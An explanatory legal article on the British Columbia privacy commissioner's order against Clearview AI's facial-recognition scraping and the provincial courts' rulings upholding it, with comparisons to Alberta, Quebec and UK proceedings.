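# British Columbia's Order Against Clearview AI and the Court Challenge

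## What did Clearview do, and how did the case reach the courts?

Clearview AI is a private American company that sells facial recognition software, mainly to police forces and other government agencies. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with billions of faces that the company has copied from the open web. The Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia (the Commissioner) is an independent officer who oversees how private organisations in the province handle personal information. In December 2021 the Commissioner issued Order P21-08 (the Order) under the province's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). The Order required Clearview to stop serving clients in the province and to make best efforts both to stop collecting the faces of people there without their consent and to delete those it had already collected. Clearview challenged the Order in two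 courts and lost in both, most recently in February 2026, and then asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case.

Clearview is based in the United States and had withdrawn from Canada more than a year before the Order. It maintains that it copied only pictures that anyone could view online. The courts had to decide whether any of this put the company beyond the reach of a provincial privacy law.

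### How the search engine works

In 2020 Clearview explained its system to four Canadian privacy regulators, who set out the explanation in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), or the Joint Report. The process starts with an image crawler, a program that visits public web pages and copies any image in which it detects a face. This kind of automated copying is usually called scraping. The crawler also copies the title, description and source link attached to each image. Clearview stores all of this indefinitely, so a photograph stays in the database even after the person who posted it has taken it down.

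A neural network, software that has learned from examples to recognise patterns, then converts each face into a "vector", a numerical description of the face's lines in 512 data points. Every image in the database has one. In the Court of Appeal's judgment, *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), Justice Iyer used "facial data" to mean the images, web details and vectors together.

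A client, such as a police officer with a still from a security camera, uploads a picture to the app. The software computes a vector for the picture, compares it with all the stored vectors and returns the matching images as thumbnails with titles, descriptions and links. Each link leads to the page where the crawler found the photograph. Clearview told the regulators that it holds no names, addresses, nationalities, birth dates or locations, but the linked page may well be a social media profile that includes several of these. Clearview stores the pictures that clients upload separately, and they do not appear in search results.

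Clearview likened the app to an image search engine and asked the regulators why they were treating it differently from other search engines. They replied that they were investigating Clearview and were offering no opinion on anyone else. Clearview also said that its crawler does not collect anything behind a privacy setting and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner can list pages that automated programs should skip. But Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn sent cease-and-desist letters accusing Clearview of breaking their terms of service. Clearview replied that the First Amendment to the US Constitution gave it a right to scrape public information.

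Clearview's crawler collects images of faces from any country, and the company keeps no record of which country each image came from. Nobody therefore knows how many of the images show people in Canada, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners thought it a "relative certainty" that the number was in the millions.

The database has grown quickly. It held more than three billion images at the time of the Canadian investigation, and in 2023 an Australian tribunal put it at 30 billion. ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026) reports that a contract with the US border agency gave access to more than 60 billion. The latest figure, from the company profile on Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* page, is over 70 billion.

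These are counts of images, not people. In the Court of Appeal's decision, Iyer began by writing that Clearview's database covered some three billion "individuals" in 2017, and gave the Australian figure, in images, only later. The opening number looks like a slip, because the regulators counted three billion images and one person can appear in dozens of them. ID Tech Wire has reported that Clearview does not know how many individuals are in its database. The date is also doubtful, because Clearview's founders set up the company that year.

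The regulators listed the accuracy of Clearview's matching among their concerns, but they made no technical assessment or finding on it. Their case against Clearview did not depend on the app making mistakes. Clearview gave them the results of a test by a panel it had commissioned, which reported 100% accuracy. The panel claimed to have followed a method of the American Civil Liberties Union, whose own team called the study "misleading". The regulators cited research on facial recognition in general by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that false positives (matches between two different people) were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and Black faces as for white ones.

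### Police trials and the withdrawal from Canada

Press reports in early 2020 revealed that Canadian police forces and some private organisations had been using the tool. Clearview told the regulators that organisations across Canada had opened 48 accounts and run thousands of searches. The only paying customer was the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, which also does provincial and municipal policing. The others had free trials. Various provincial agencies kept their trial accounts for several months, and the number of searches per account ranged from tens to hundreds, with one account reaching the thousands.

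Clearview argued that few Canadians would have used its services and that the only user apart from those on trials was "one Canadian entity", the RCMP. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada was not persuaded. The company had courted Canadian police with promotional material, testimonials from Canadian officers and presentations made for particular agencies, and it had publicly described Canada as part of its core market. On this view, free trials were a way of selling accounts, and it mattered little that only one sale went through. Clearview's terms of service restricted the app to "legitimate law enforcement and investigative purposes", but it had also given trials to private companies.

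In March 2020, during the investigation, Clearview suspended every Canadian user except the RCMP, and in July 2020 it left the Canadian market altogether. But it kept scraping, and Iyer found that it was still acquiring facial data from people all over the world, including British Columbians. The judgment therefore treats July 2020 as the point when Clearview stopped doing business in the province and was only collecting data.

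### The joint investigation

In February 2020, the federal privacy commissioner, Quebec's access and privacy commission, and the commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta opened investigations into Clearview and decided to run them jointly. They took written submissions from the company over the following months and met with it twice in June. On 29 October 2020, they sent Clearview their preliminary findings. Clearview then argued for the first time that none of the four regulators had any authority over it, because all its activities took place in the United States.

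The regulators published the Joint Report on 2 February 2021. They concluded that Clearview had gathered and used people's faces without the consent that the law required, and for a purpose that a reasonable person would find inappropriate. They recommended that the company

- stop offering its facial recognition service to clients in Canada;
- stop collecting, using and disclosing images and facial vectors taken from individuals in Canada;
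- delete the ones it already had.

Clearview had seen these recommendations in draft and rejected the findings behind them. It argued that any harm to Canadians was hypothetical and no worse than the harm from a Google search of a person's name. It said it was "prepared to consider" staying out of Canada for another two years while the regulators wrote guidance on artificial intelligence, and suggested that they suspend the investigation and publish nothing. During the suspension, it would try, on a best-efforts basis and without conceding anything, to limit its collection of images that it could identify as Canadian. The regulators refused, partly because they wanted other companies considering similar products to be able to read the findings.

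After the Joint Report was published, Clearview confirmed that it was no longer serving Canadian clients. It called the other two recommendations unjustified and said that it could not possibly comply with them. This seems hard to reconcile with its earlier offer to try to limit collection, although it had not guaranteed that the attempt would succeed.

### Consent, and the power to give orders

Under section 6 of PIPA, an organisation may not collect, use or disclose an individual's personal information without that individual's consent, unless the Act allows it. Nobody in the case disputed that facial data is personal information, and Clearview acknowledged that it had never asked anyone for consent. How explicit the consent must be depends on the circumstances. In joint guidelines, the federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators asked organisations to generally obtain express consent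 where the information is sensitive, where people would not expect the use, or where it creates a real risk of significant harm.

The Act has exceptions to its consent requirement, and Clearview's defence relied heavily on the one for information from certain listed public sources. Sections 11, 14 and 17 also limit organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Both rules serve the aim in section 2, which recognises the individual's right to protect personal information and the need of organisations to use it for appropriate purposes.

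The four regulators agreed on what Clearview had done wrong, but they had different powers. Canada's federal privacy statute for business, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, allows the federal commissioner to investigate, publish findings and recommend changes. If a company refuses, only the Federal Court can issue a binding order. British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own private-sector privacy statutes, and their regulators can make orders directly. In British Columbia, PIPA authorises the Commissioner to investigate without waiting for a complaint and then to order an organisation to comply.

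When Clearview refused, the federal commissioner could only choose whether to go to court, but the provincial commissioners were free to act. British Columbia's Commissioner first asked Clearview about litigation in Illinois, where the company had agreed to take steps to keep residents' faces out of its searches. Clearview answered that it could not do anything similar for people in British Columbia, and did not explain why. The Commissioner then issued the Order. Alberta and Quebec issued similar orders, which Clearview also challenged in court.

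### The Order in court

The British Columbia proceedings ran for a little over four years. (The Supreme Court of British Columbia, despite its name, is the province's trial court. The Court of Appeal sits above it, and the Supreme Court of Canada above both.)

- 14 December 2021: the Commissioner issued the Order.
- 18 December 2024: Justice Shergill of the Supreme Court of British Columbia dismissed Clearview's challenge.
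- 28 October 2025: Justices Horsman, Iyer and Riley of the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal in Vancouver.
- 18 February 2026: the three judges unanimously dismissed the appeal, in reasons written by Justice Iyer.

Clearview applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision-maker acted lawfully. The court does not redo the Commissioner's investigation. How closely it examines the decision depends on the standard of review, and two standards applied here. Under correctness, the court decides the question itself, without deferring to the decision-maker. Under reasonableness, it considers whether the decision-maker's reasons justify the result, and it may uphold a decision it would not have made.

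Clearview raised the same three grounds in both courts, and the parties agreed on the standard of review for each. Clearview first argued that a provincial statute could not constitutionally apply to a company in its position. The standard for this ground was correctness, because the courts decide the limits of a province's power. The standard for the other two was reasonableness. Clearview argued that PIPA did not require it to get consent, because the photographs were publicly available and its purpose was reasonable, and that the terms of the Order were unnecessary, unenforceable or too broad.

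The Court of Appeal owed no deference to Justice Shergill either. As Iyer explained, an appeal court in a judicial review "steps into the shoes of the lower court" and looks at the original decision afresh. Here the court also had to look at the Joint Report, since the Commissioner had incorporated all of it into his decision.

The two standards give the rulings different weight. The judges decided for themselves that PIPA can constitutionally apply to Clearview. On consent, they upheld the Commissioner because his reading of PIPA was reasonable, without deciding whether it was the only possible reading.

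## What does the Order require, and can it be enforced?

Michael McEvoy, then the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, signed *Order P21-08* on 14 December 2021. The Order has three terms. The first bans Clearview from offering clients in British Columbia the facial recognition services that the regulators had investigated, which rely on images and vectors collected from individuals in the province without their consent. The second requires Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting, using and disclosing those images and vectors, and the third requires it to make best efforts to delete the ones it already has.

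Clearview can easily obey the ban because it knows who its clients are. It does not know whose faces are in its database, and there the Commissioner asked it to comply to the best of its ability rather than guarantee a result. He wrote in his reasons that Clearview should "at the very least" give information from British Columbia and its residents the same safeguards it had given to information from Illinois. Clearview had until 25 January 2022 to comply and send written evidence of compliance. The terms have no end date.

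### The letters of 2021 and the Illinois Measures

On 26 April 2021, the four regulators wrote to Clearview to ask whether it intended to follow the Joint Report's recommendations. They asked it to propose how it would stop collecting images of Canadian faces and delete the ones it had, and warned that three of them would seek binding orders if it refused.

Clearview replied on 25 May that it was willing to stay out of Canada for another 18 months. If it returned, it would offer an audit trail of searches and require every client to have a facial recognition policy. It said the recommendations on collection and deletion were impossible to follow because a photograph alone does not show whether the people in it were in Canada at the time, or whether they are Canadian citizens or residents.

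The offer of 18 months probably did not help Clearview, because the Commissioner took it as a sign that the company was considering returning to the province with changes that would not address the lack of consent.

The regulators also had a reason to doubt that the rest was impossible. In May 2020, BuzzFeed News had published a memorandum that Clearview filed in *Mutnick v. Clearview AI*, a case in a US federal court in Illinois, to oppose a preliminary injunction. The memorandum described the steps that the Court of Appeal later called the Illinois Measures. Many of them relied on metadata, the information attached to an image file, which sometimes includes the place where someone took the picture. Clearview told the court that it

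- had blocked clients from searching any photo in its database that was geolocated in Illinois;
- would make no vectors from images whose metadata linked them to Illinois, from images on servers with Illinois internet addresses, or from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their URLs;
- would not run a search on a client's picture if its metadata pointed to Illinois;
- was cancelling the accounts of all Illinois clients, and of private clients everywhere;
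- was setting up a way for Illinois residents to opt out.

The Alberta and British Columbia commissioners wrote separately to Clearview in September 2021, asking why it could not do the same for their provinces. Clearview answered both on 5 October. *Order P2021-12* (2021), by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, gives the fuller version of its answer, in which Clearview called location metadata "a very imperfect proxy" for identifying people from Illinois. Even when a photo has such metadata, it shows only where the photo was taken, not where the people in it live. In Illinois, Clearview had made a limited promise to act in good faith on rough clues like these. The Canadian regulators wanted it to stop collecting the faces of people in Canada altogether, which Clearview said "simply cannot be done".

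Clearview was right that a photo may not reveal where the people in it live. If a family from Vancouver takes a picture on a beach in Mexico and a cousin posts it on an American website, nothing in the file connects it to British Columbia. A geofence (a filter based on location) would miss that family and catch tourists photographed in Vancouver. But these limits did not explain why Clearview could not take the same imperfect steps in Canada. The Commissioner concluded that this was "not a question of cannot but rather will not".

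### The Alberta and Quebec orders

Alberta's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Jill Clayton, dated her order 7 December 2021. Her office published it a week later, on the same day as the other two orders, in *Clearview AI Ordered to Comply with Alberta's Privacy Law* (2021). The order requires Clearview to stop offering the services in Alberta, stop collecting facial data from individuals there, and delete what it has, with no mention of best efforts. The next paragraph of the order is much milder, because it says that to comply, Clearview must take "similar good faith steps" to those in the Illinois memorandum and report on them within 50 days, by 26 January 2022. Clayton reasoned that if Clearview could offer an Illinois court a very imperfect proxy, nothing prevented her from ordering one. She also reserved the right to issue further orders. Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta* reports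 that in 2025 the Court of King's Bench of Alberta found her office's reading of the province's consent rules reasonable.

Quebec's order is the strictest of the three. The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (2021) gave Clearview notice of the order on 28 September, received its objections a month later and issued the decision on 14 December. Clearview must stop compiling files on people, and stop collecting images and making vectors from them without consent. Within 90 days of receiving the decision, it must also destroy the images and vectors it obtained without consent. The order does not mention best efforts or the steps that would satisfy it. Each term covers what Clearview does while carrying on an enterprise in Quebec, whereas British Columbia's test refers to "individuals". The Commission considers collecting personal information in Quebec in order to sell it to be part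 of carrying on an enterprise there.

Clearview told the Commission that it could not identify every potential Quebec resident in its database. The Commission went further in its answer than either of the other regulators. It said that Clearview should have made sure its practices were lawful before it started, and that any impossibility was the result of its own conduct. The Commission wrote that it would be incongruous for a company to keep unlawfully obtained information and profit from it because the company could not identify that information. The Commission also thought that metadata could help identify the images, as it had in Illinois.

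The Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec described its order as enforceable, subject to an appeal to the Court of Québec, in its news release *La Commission ordonne à Clearview AI de cesser ses pratiques de reconnaissance*. In March 2025, that court partly granted Clearview's request for a confidentiality and sealing order. As of 2 April 2026, more than four years after the Commission's order, Davidson and Ariganello knew of no decision on the merits (*Scraping The Surface*, 2026).

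### Unnecessary, vague or too broad?

Justice Shergill rejected all three of Clearview's objections to the terms of the Order, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the result.

Clearview first objected that a ban was unnecessary because it had already left the province. Iyer replied that, on the evidence before the Commissioner, Clearview had left only temporarily, and apparently because of the investigation. The judgment quotes Justice Feasby of the Alberta court, who had written that the rule of law "would not mean much" if a company could escape an investigation's consequences by leaving. The dates support Iyer, since Clearview's promise to stay away for 18 months from May 2021 ran out in November 2022.

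Clearview's objection to "best efforts" was harder to answer. It accepted that such wording can be appropriate, but argued that this Order did not make clear what it had to do, because the Commissioner had neither ordered it to adopt the Illinois Measures nor told it that they would be enough. It also argued that "individuals" in British Columbia was vaguer than "residents". Iyer answered that best-efforts orders are routine in privacy cases because they can be fitted to the organisation and the problem. The Supreme Court of Canada had also approved the phrase in *Doucet-Boudreau v. Nova Scotia* (2003), a case about constitutional remedies against governments. Clearview relied on a case about an interim order to preserve property, which had not used the words "best efforts". Since Clearview had never explained why it could not copy the Illinois Measures, the Commissioner could reasonably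 require it to "engage with the Commissioner and satisfy him" about what it could do.

So Clearview would have to work out with the Commissioner what counts as compliance. The Commissioner's reasons set the Illinois Measures as a minimum, but even copying them exactly would probably fall short of the Order. The Order covers both images and vectors, and its third term is about deletion. In Illinois, Clearview blocked searches of existing photos but kept the photos, and it promised the block only until the litigation ended. Its specific promises about new images were that it would not make vectors from them, not that it would leave the images themselves alone.

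An opt-out would identify some of the British Columbians whom metadata misses, because they would come forward themselves. But PIPA requires consent before collection, and an opt-out helps only those who know about Clearview and write to it. The Order does not make clear how much more than an opt-out the Commissioner could demand. Alberta's order is clearer because it lists the steps Clearview must take to comply.

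The vagueness of "best efforts" matters mainly to a company that has tried to comply and wants to know if it has done enough, because a company that takes no steps has not made its best efforts on any reading. Clearview also apparently had some idea of what the phrase meant, since it had offered in 2020 to limit its collection of Canadian images on a "best efforts" basis.

Iyer gives the least attention to the complaint that the Order was overbroad, listing it in the heading of the discussion but not answering it separately. Earlier in the judgment, Iyer leaves Clearview free to challenge the need for an order with no end date. In the section on remedy, Iyer finds the ban reasonable because Clearview's departure was temporary, but does not say how long a ban could reasonably last.

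### Suspension, fines and damages

The Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's news release, *Commissioner orders Clearview AI to stop collecting, delete images of British Columbians* (2021), described the Order as "legally binding, subject only to judicial review". Judicial review is a large exception. Under section 53 of PIPA, as published by BC Publications, an organisation has 30 days to comply with an order, but applying for judicial review within that time automatically suspends the order "until a court orders otherwise".

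The automatic suspension was disputed in an earlier case before the Supreme Court of British Columbia (2017) because the petitioner had not served the application within 30 days. Clearview seems to have met the time limit. The Commissioner's deadline of 25 January 2022 fell exactly 30 weekdays after the Order, so he probably counted working days, and the trial court's file number, S220204, suggests that Clearview filed very early in 2022. If so, the suspension began before Clearview had to do anything.

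It is less clear whether the suspension has ended and, if so, when. Section 53 does not specify whether a judgment dismissing the challenge lifts the suspension, or what happens during an appeal. The Court of Appeal's judgment does not mention the suspension.

Failing to comply with an order that is in force is an offence under section 56. The maximum fine is $10,000 for an individual and $100,000 for an organisation, and the section sets no higher maximum for large companies or long-running breaches. The same maximums apply to obstructing the Commissioner, knowingly making false statements to him, and using deception or coercion to collect personal information unlawfully. The Commissioner cannot impose these fines, but he may give the Attorney General evidence of an offence.

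PIPA also allows the Commissioner to ask the court to punish people for contempt if they refuse to testify or produce documents, or if they disobey directions at a hearing. This power does not extend to a company that ignores a final order, but the Act does not limit any other contempt powers the court has. PIPA has no section headed "Enforcement of orders of commissioner", although BC Laws lists one in the province's privacy statute for public bodies.

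Individuals may be able to get damages under section 57. Once an order is final because there is "no further right of appeal", a person it affects can sue for actual harm caused by the breach. Clearview filed its last reply on its application for leave to appeal on 1 June 2026, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia*. Because Clearview needs permission to appeal, a claimant might argue that it no longer has a *right* of appeal and that the Order is already final. It would be safer to wait for the Supreme Court's decision.

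Claimants would also have to show that Clearview had images of their faces and that this had harmed them. The first requirement has already caused difficulty in a separate proposed class action in the federal courts. Clearview objected to the class definition because people would have to ask the company whether they were included. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected that objection and revived the case in July 2025, according to *Court revives Clearview AI class action* (Singh, 2025).

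### Compliance, and enforcement in the United States

Clearview appears to be doing what the first term requires, though it left Canada before the Order was made. In October 2021 it told the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec that it was blocking Canadian internet addresses from its search engine. There is no sign that it has complied on collection. It has continued scraping, and Iyer recorded its position that it could not exclude British Columbia. If the Order is still suspended, Clearview may not be breaching it, whatever its obligations under PIPA itself.

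Clearview's offices and servers are all in the United States. Iyer held that the Order was "enforceable" in response to a dispute over whether its wording was precise enough. The judgment does not discuss how British Columbia would collect a fine from a company with no assets in the province, or check what it had deleted from an American server. PIPA allows the Commissioner to enter an organisation's premises and demand documents, but Clearview has no premises in British Columbia.

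Canadian courts have been willing to issue orders against companies located elsewhere. In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a British Columbia injunction that required Google to remove certain websites from its search results worldwide, although Google had no office, servers or resident staff in the province. But Google sold advertising to clients in British Columbia, so it had business there to protect. Clearview gave up its Canadian business in 2020, so it has much less to lose from a fine or a further court order. The Commissioner would have more leverage if Clearview came back, because the company would then have local clients and income to lose, and signing up even one client would break the only term of the Order that does not depend on best efforts.

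## Can a province regulate a foreign company that has left its market?

The Canadian constitution lets a province make laws only for matters within the province. A statute like PIPA can apply to an outside company only if the company's activities have a "sufficient" connection to the province, which courts also call a "real and substantial" connection. Clearview and the Commissioner agreed on this test but disagreed about whether a company with no office, staff or clients in British Columbia could meet it just by copying photographs of people there.

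Both British Columbia courts held that it could.

### The constitutional test

The modern test comes from *Unifund Assurance Co. v. Insurance Corp. of British Columbia* (2003), in which the outsider won. The Supreme Court of Canada held that an Ontario insurance statute did not bind British Columbia's public car insurer over a crash in British Columbia. The Court restated the test in *Sharp v. Autorité des marchés financiers* (2023) as four propositions, which Iyer quoted in the 2026 appeal. In plainer words:

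1. A province's law cannot apply to matters that lack a sufficient connection to the province.
2. Whether a connection is sufficient depends on the relationship between the province, the subject of the law, and the person or company that the province wants to regulate.
3. Applying the law to an outsider must also respect the "order and fairness" on which Canada's federal system rests.
4. Courts apply order and fairness flexibly, depending on the subject of the law.

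In *Sharp*, Quebec's securities regulator pursued people outside the province over an alleged "pump-and-dump", a scheme to talk up a share price and then sell the shares. The Court explained that "order" refers to respect between jurisdictions and "fairness" to how the outsider is treated. It also distinguished this test from the similarly named one for deciding whether a court can hear a lawsuit against a foreign defendant.

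British Columbia's Court of Appeal had settled in *McCabe v. British Columbia (Securities Commission)* (2016) that the connection to the province does not have to be the strongest one. Clearview therefore could not win by showing that it had closer ties to the United States.

### The 2024 ruling

Scassa's *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* recounts that the four privacy regulators had already found a real and substantial connection to each of their jurisdictions. In December 2024 Justice Shergill agreed for British Columbia, holding that collecting facial data over the internet from individuals in the province was itself a sufficient connection. She also considered Clearview's work with local police, according to Lexpert's *BC Supreme Court orders Clearview AI to stop collecting images of individuals*.

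Torys' *BC court requires Clearview AI's facial recognition software to comply* (2025), a law firm's note, summarises her ruling as a rule about residence. On that reading, the privacy law of the place where people live protects their information even after it goes online, and a business that collects it can create a connection with that place. This does not quite match the Order, which covers "individuals in British Columbia" and so might include tourists. On appeal, Iyer also wrote of individuals in the province, without saying whether they had to live there.

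### Business before July 2020

Iyer considered the periods before and after Clearview left in July 2020 separately. Before then, Clearview marketed its software to organisations in British Columbia. This was "doing business" in the province, whether the users paid or had free trials, and Clearview did not dispute that it was a sufficient connection at the time.

Clearview argued that its connection to British Columbia ended when it left the market. Otherwise, it said, a company that had once offered a free trial in the province would be subject to provincial law forever, even if it left because it disliked a change in regulation.

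Iyer replied that a regulator can still make orders about what a company did while it was in the province, and that those orders can restrict what it does in future. In *Sharp*, the Quebec regulator asked in 2017 for five-year bans against people who no longer did business in Quebec, over conduct in 2011–13.

*Sharp* supports the principle, but the bans in that case would have expired, while the Order has no end date. Clearview's past business in the province easily justifies a ban on serving local clients, but it is a weaker reason to stop the company from copying photographs years after it left. Most of the argument about jurisdiction concerned that later copying.

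### Copying after July 2020

Clearview relied on a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada case about music downloads and copyright, usually called *SOCAN* after the composers' society that brought it. Justice Binnie had compared internet communications to telephone calls, which are "both here and there". He listed the locations of the content provider, the host server, the intermediaries and the end user as factors that could connect a communication to Canada.

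Clearview argued that most of these factors did not connect it to British Columbia. It said that even if the people posting the photographs were in the province, there was no evidence that its own servers, or those of Facebook and the other platforms, were there. It also said that its end users were elsewhere, because it no longer marketed its service in the province.

Iyer gave these locations less weight because the internet has changed so much in twenty years. People can upload and download from anywhere, a company's servers may be far from its offices, and some servers are virtual. Many companies now make their money by gathering information from websites all over the world. *SOCAN* had partly allowed for this change in weight. Binnie had said that the weight of each factor would vary with the circumstances, and he did not consider the location of a host server sufficient by itself.

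The Google case, *Equustek*, was more useful to the Commissioner. The trial judge had found that Google did business in British Columbia partly because it sold advertising there. In the Court of Appeal, Justice Groberman added that Google's web crawler also gathered information in the province, which he called an "active process of obtaining data" and a key part of Google's business. Clearview's crawler gathers images of faces in much the same way.

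Google had warned that this reasoning would give every state in the world jurisdiction over its search services. The trial judge accepted that it might, but said this was a natural consequence of doing business on a global scale.

*Equustek* does not settle the matter, though. Google had advertising clients in British Columbia, so the courts did not have to decide whether crawling alone was enough to establish jurisdiction. At the Supreme Court of Canada, Google stopped disputing jurisdiction and argued only about the injunction's worldwide reach. *Equustek* also concerned a court's power over Google, whereas the Clearview case concerns the reach of a statute, and under *Sharp*, courts must keep those questions separate. Iyer called the comments in *Equustek* "instructive" but did not explain how far they apply to the Clearview case.

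### The claim that Clearview could not exclude British Columbia

Clearview described its crawler as indifferent to location. If it copied faces in British Columbia, it said, this was merely "incidental" to its operation.

Iyer drew the opposite conclusion. Access to British Columbia, like access to everywhere else, was "essential" to Clearview's business because the company needs to gather faces worldwide to build its database and says it cannot leave the province out.

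"Essential" seems too strong a word for the images of British Columbians, because Clearview could probably still sell its database of 30 billion images without them. But Clearview chose a method that collects faces from everywhere, and it uses the size of the database as a selling point, so it is hard to see its collection in any one place as an accident.

Before the Order, Clearview told the Commissioner that it could not take steps like the Illinois Measures for British Columbians. Its claim that it could not exclude them then helped to show that the province could regulate it. If Clearview had said that it could filter them out, it would have strengthened its argument about jurisdiction but weakened its argument about the Order.

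PIPA protects the right to personal privacy, which the Supreme Court of Canada has called "quasi-constitutional", and Iyer thought that right at least as important as the enforcement of securities law in *Sharp*. Clearview objected that a provincial statute's importance cannot extend its reach beyond the province's borders. Iyer answered that the right to privacy is broader than PIPA, which is only one of the laws protecting it, and that the public interest in that right is relevant to the test. If Clearview were correct, any company gathering personal information through a global search engine would be immune from domestic privacy laws.

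That last argument does more to explain why a province would want this power than to prove that it has it. Still, under *Sharp*, courts must consider the subject of the law, and a privacy statute that applied only to data on servers in the province would protect people very little online.

### Following one photograph

Suppose a woman who lives in Vancouver posts a picture of herself on a public Instagram account. Clearview's crawler copies it to a server in the United States. A year later, a police officer in Ohio uploads a still from a security camera, and Clearview returns her picture as a match.

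If a court simply counted locations, British Columbia would do badly. The woman is there, but Clearview, its server and the officer are not, and Instagram's server could be anywhere. Under the approach in the 2026 judgment, a court would look at the relationships instead:

- **British Columbia and privacy.** The woman is in the province, and PIPA exists to give people there some control over their personal information.
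- **Clearview and privacy.** Clearview collects her picture, uses it to make a vector, and discloses it to the officer. PIPA regulates all of these activities.
- **Clearview and British Columbia.** Clearview has no clients in the province, but it took her picture through a systematic worldwide collection that includes the province.

The court would then consider order and fairness. American law does not displace PIPA, even if it regulates the same search. Applying PIPA is also not obviously unfair to Clearview, which knows that its crawler copies the faces of people in British Columbia even if it cannot tell which faces are theirs.

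PIPA would therefore apply to Clearview's handling of the picture, and Clearview would need either her consent or an exception. The Order requires Clearview to make best efforts not to show her picture to the Ohio police, although it does not bind the police themselves. A provincial regulator can therefore affect a search that takes place entirely in the United States. The answer would be less certain for a tourist who posts a selfie from Vancouver and then flies home.

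### Clearview's objections

Clearview argued that this reasoning led "inexorably" to PIPA applying as soon as its crawler copied one photograph of one person in British Columbia. Iyer answered that those were not the facts before the court. Clearview had amassed billions of images, had said it could not restrict its crawler geographically, and had not identified any criteria limiting what it collected. PIPA applies to Clearview's copying of the Vancouver woman's picture because Clearview takes so many others in the same way.

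Clearview also gave the example of an ordinary website that records where its visitors are. It said PIPA would apply to the website's owner if one visitor were in British Columbia, even if the owner had never tried to attract anyone from the province. It added that a misleading online advertisement could likewise expose a company to British Columbia's consumer protection law.

Iyer distinguished the "incidental touching" of someone's data from a systematic effort to acquire faces and exploit them commercially, and said that the ruling had no bearing on the consumer law example. This distinction does not fully resolve the website example, because a large online shop also collects its visitors' data systematically and for profit. A better distinction might be that visitors choose to go to the shop, whereas Clearview seeks out people who have never dealt with it. Iyer did not put it that way,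 and a later court could distinguish the cases differently.

Clearview finally objected that several regulators might impose competing rules on the same activity. Iyer relied on *Sharp*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada described overlapping jurisdiction as "a feature, not a flaw" of modern securities regulation. That passage was about respect between provinces, though, and Clearview is in another country. Even if Clearview is right that the US Constitution protects its scraping, it has no duty to scrape, so it could follow Canadian law without breaking American law.

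### Companies that collect little, or can filter

BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026), another law firm's commentary, describes the appeal ruling as upholding the "broad reach" of provincial privacy laws. That is fair for companies like Clearview. But Iyer tied the result to Clearview's enormous collection and its inability to exclude the province, and did not say what would happen if either were missing.

PIPA might well not apply to a company that filters out British Columbians but misses a few, because the remaining pictures would seem to give it only an incidental connection to the province. No fixed number of pictures determines when PIPA would apply. Rough filters like the Illinois Measures would probably not take Clearview outside PIPA, because the company would still hold many faces from the province in photographs with no location attached.

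A company that could filter out British Columbians' faces but chose not to would be in a weaker position to resist PIPA. It could no longer be said to need those faces because it was unable to exclude them, but it would be keeping them deliberately, which seems a closer connection to the province. Otherwise, a company could avoid PIPA by building a filter and not using it, which would be an odd result.

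The size of a database alone is also a poor guide to whether PIPA should apply. An American firm that copies 10,000 profiles of dentists may pick up a dozen people who have moved to Vancouver, and it has a decent argument that this is incidental. PIPA should apply more readily to a firm that copies just 500 faces, all from a protest in Vancouver, because that firm has aimed its collection at the province.

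### The dispute in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). That dispute depends on the wording of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which has a provision covering companies outside the country if their handling of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK.

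Clearview initially won before the First-tier Tribunal in 2023. The tribunal found that Clearview's clients did the monitoring and that Clearview only enabled it. According to Burges Salmon's *Clearview AI tribunal takes a clear view on ICO's jurisdiction*, the tribunal held that the regulation did not cover Clearview because the company served only foreign law enforcement and national security agencies.

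On appeal, the Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025. According to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by someone else. The tribunal rejected the exclusion based on Clearview's foreign clients and sent the case back to be decided on the basis that the regulator had jurisdiction.

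Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal of England and Wales began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the issues as described by Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator:

- whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour;
- if not, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its clients;
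- whether its work for foreign governments puts that processing outside the UK GDPR.

The charity argued that Clearview must lose if the court finds that the company does the monitoring itself. Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denied this and said that having to delete the data could end its business. There was no sign of a judgment by early December 2026.

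Clearview's choice of clients matters much more in the London case than it did in the Vancouver one. Iyer did not need to decide whether Clearview or the police were monitoring anyone, because PIPA regulates the collection of personal information as well as its use. A win for Clearview in London would therefore not show that the British Columbia courts were wrong.

### The application to the Supreme Court of Canada

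Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada for leave to appeal on 20 April 2026, in file 42312. The Commissioner and the Attorney General of British Columbia filed responses on 20 May. The docket showed no decision when the court last updated it on 4 June, and Clearview is not among the leave decisions of 30 July in the court's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2026). There was still no sign of a decision in early December.

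The wait is not unusual. The British Columbia judgment was less than ten months old in early December, and the applications that the court dismissed on 30 July concerned judgments that were four to fourteen months old.

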